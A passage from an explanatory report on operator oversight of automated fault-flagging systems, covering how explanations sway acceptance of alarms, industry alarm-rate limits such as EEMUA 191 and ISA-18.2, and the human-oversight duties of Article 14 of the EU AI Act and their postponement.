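An explanation of this kind still leaves the operator to judge whether the event is harmful, and it may make a wrong flag more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people a program's advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results more than the advice alone did. However, the program was recommending an answer, and an explanation that only points to a measurement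 may have a different effect. Engineers should test explanations on both true and false flags, and record how often operators reject each kind.

### Limits on alarm rates

Process industries such as oil refining limit the number of alarms directly. Two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Industry guidance, notably EEMUA 191 from a British association of equipment users and the American standard ISA-18.2, now classes about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator, about two as the most that person can manage, and more than ten as a flood.

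The pump plant's 153 flags a day average one every 9.4 minutes, slightly above the acceptable rate. A plant could therefore come close to meeting the standard even if 94% of its flags were false. Rate limits protect the operator's time, but engineers have to ensure precision by other means. The average rate can also be acceptable when many flags arrive at once, such as the 100 that a dip in the power supply might cause in one minute.

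Under the guidance, engineers should design each alarm around a specific operator action. This suits a pressure alarm with a known remedy, but a novelty flag has no prepared response because nobody foresaw the event. Engineers can at least specify the first steps, such as comparing the pump with its neighbours and checking the sensor. They can also raise the threshold to reach a target alarm rate, but this makes the system miss more faults, so a plant that reports its alarm rate should also report its detection rate on planted faults.

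### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
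- stay aware of their own possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it when necessary
- intervene or stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not the dismissal of true alarms after too many false ones. It also doesn't limit false alarms or the number of referrals per person. An operator who understands automation bias could still take 16 seconds to look at the gauges. The duty to enable effective oversight is broad enough to cover such problems, but providers and regulators will have to decide how to measure them. Based on the experiments, useful measures would include response times, the share of true flags operators accept, and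 the share of false flags they reject.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in water supply, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.
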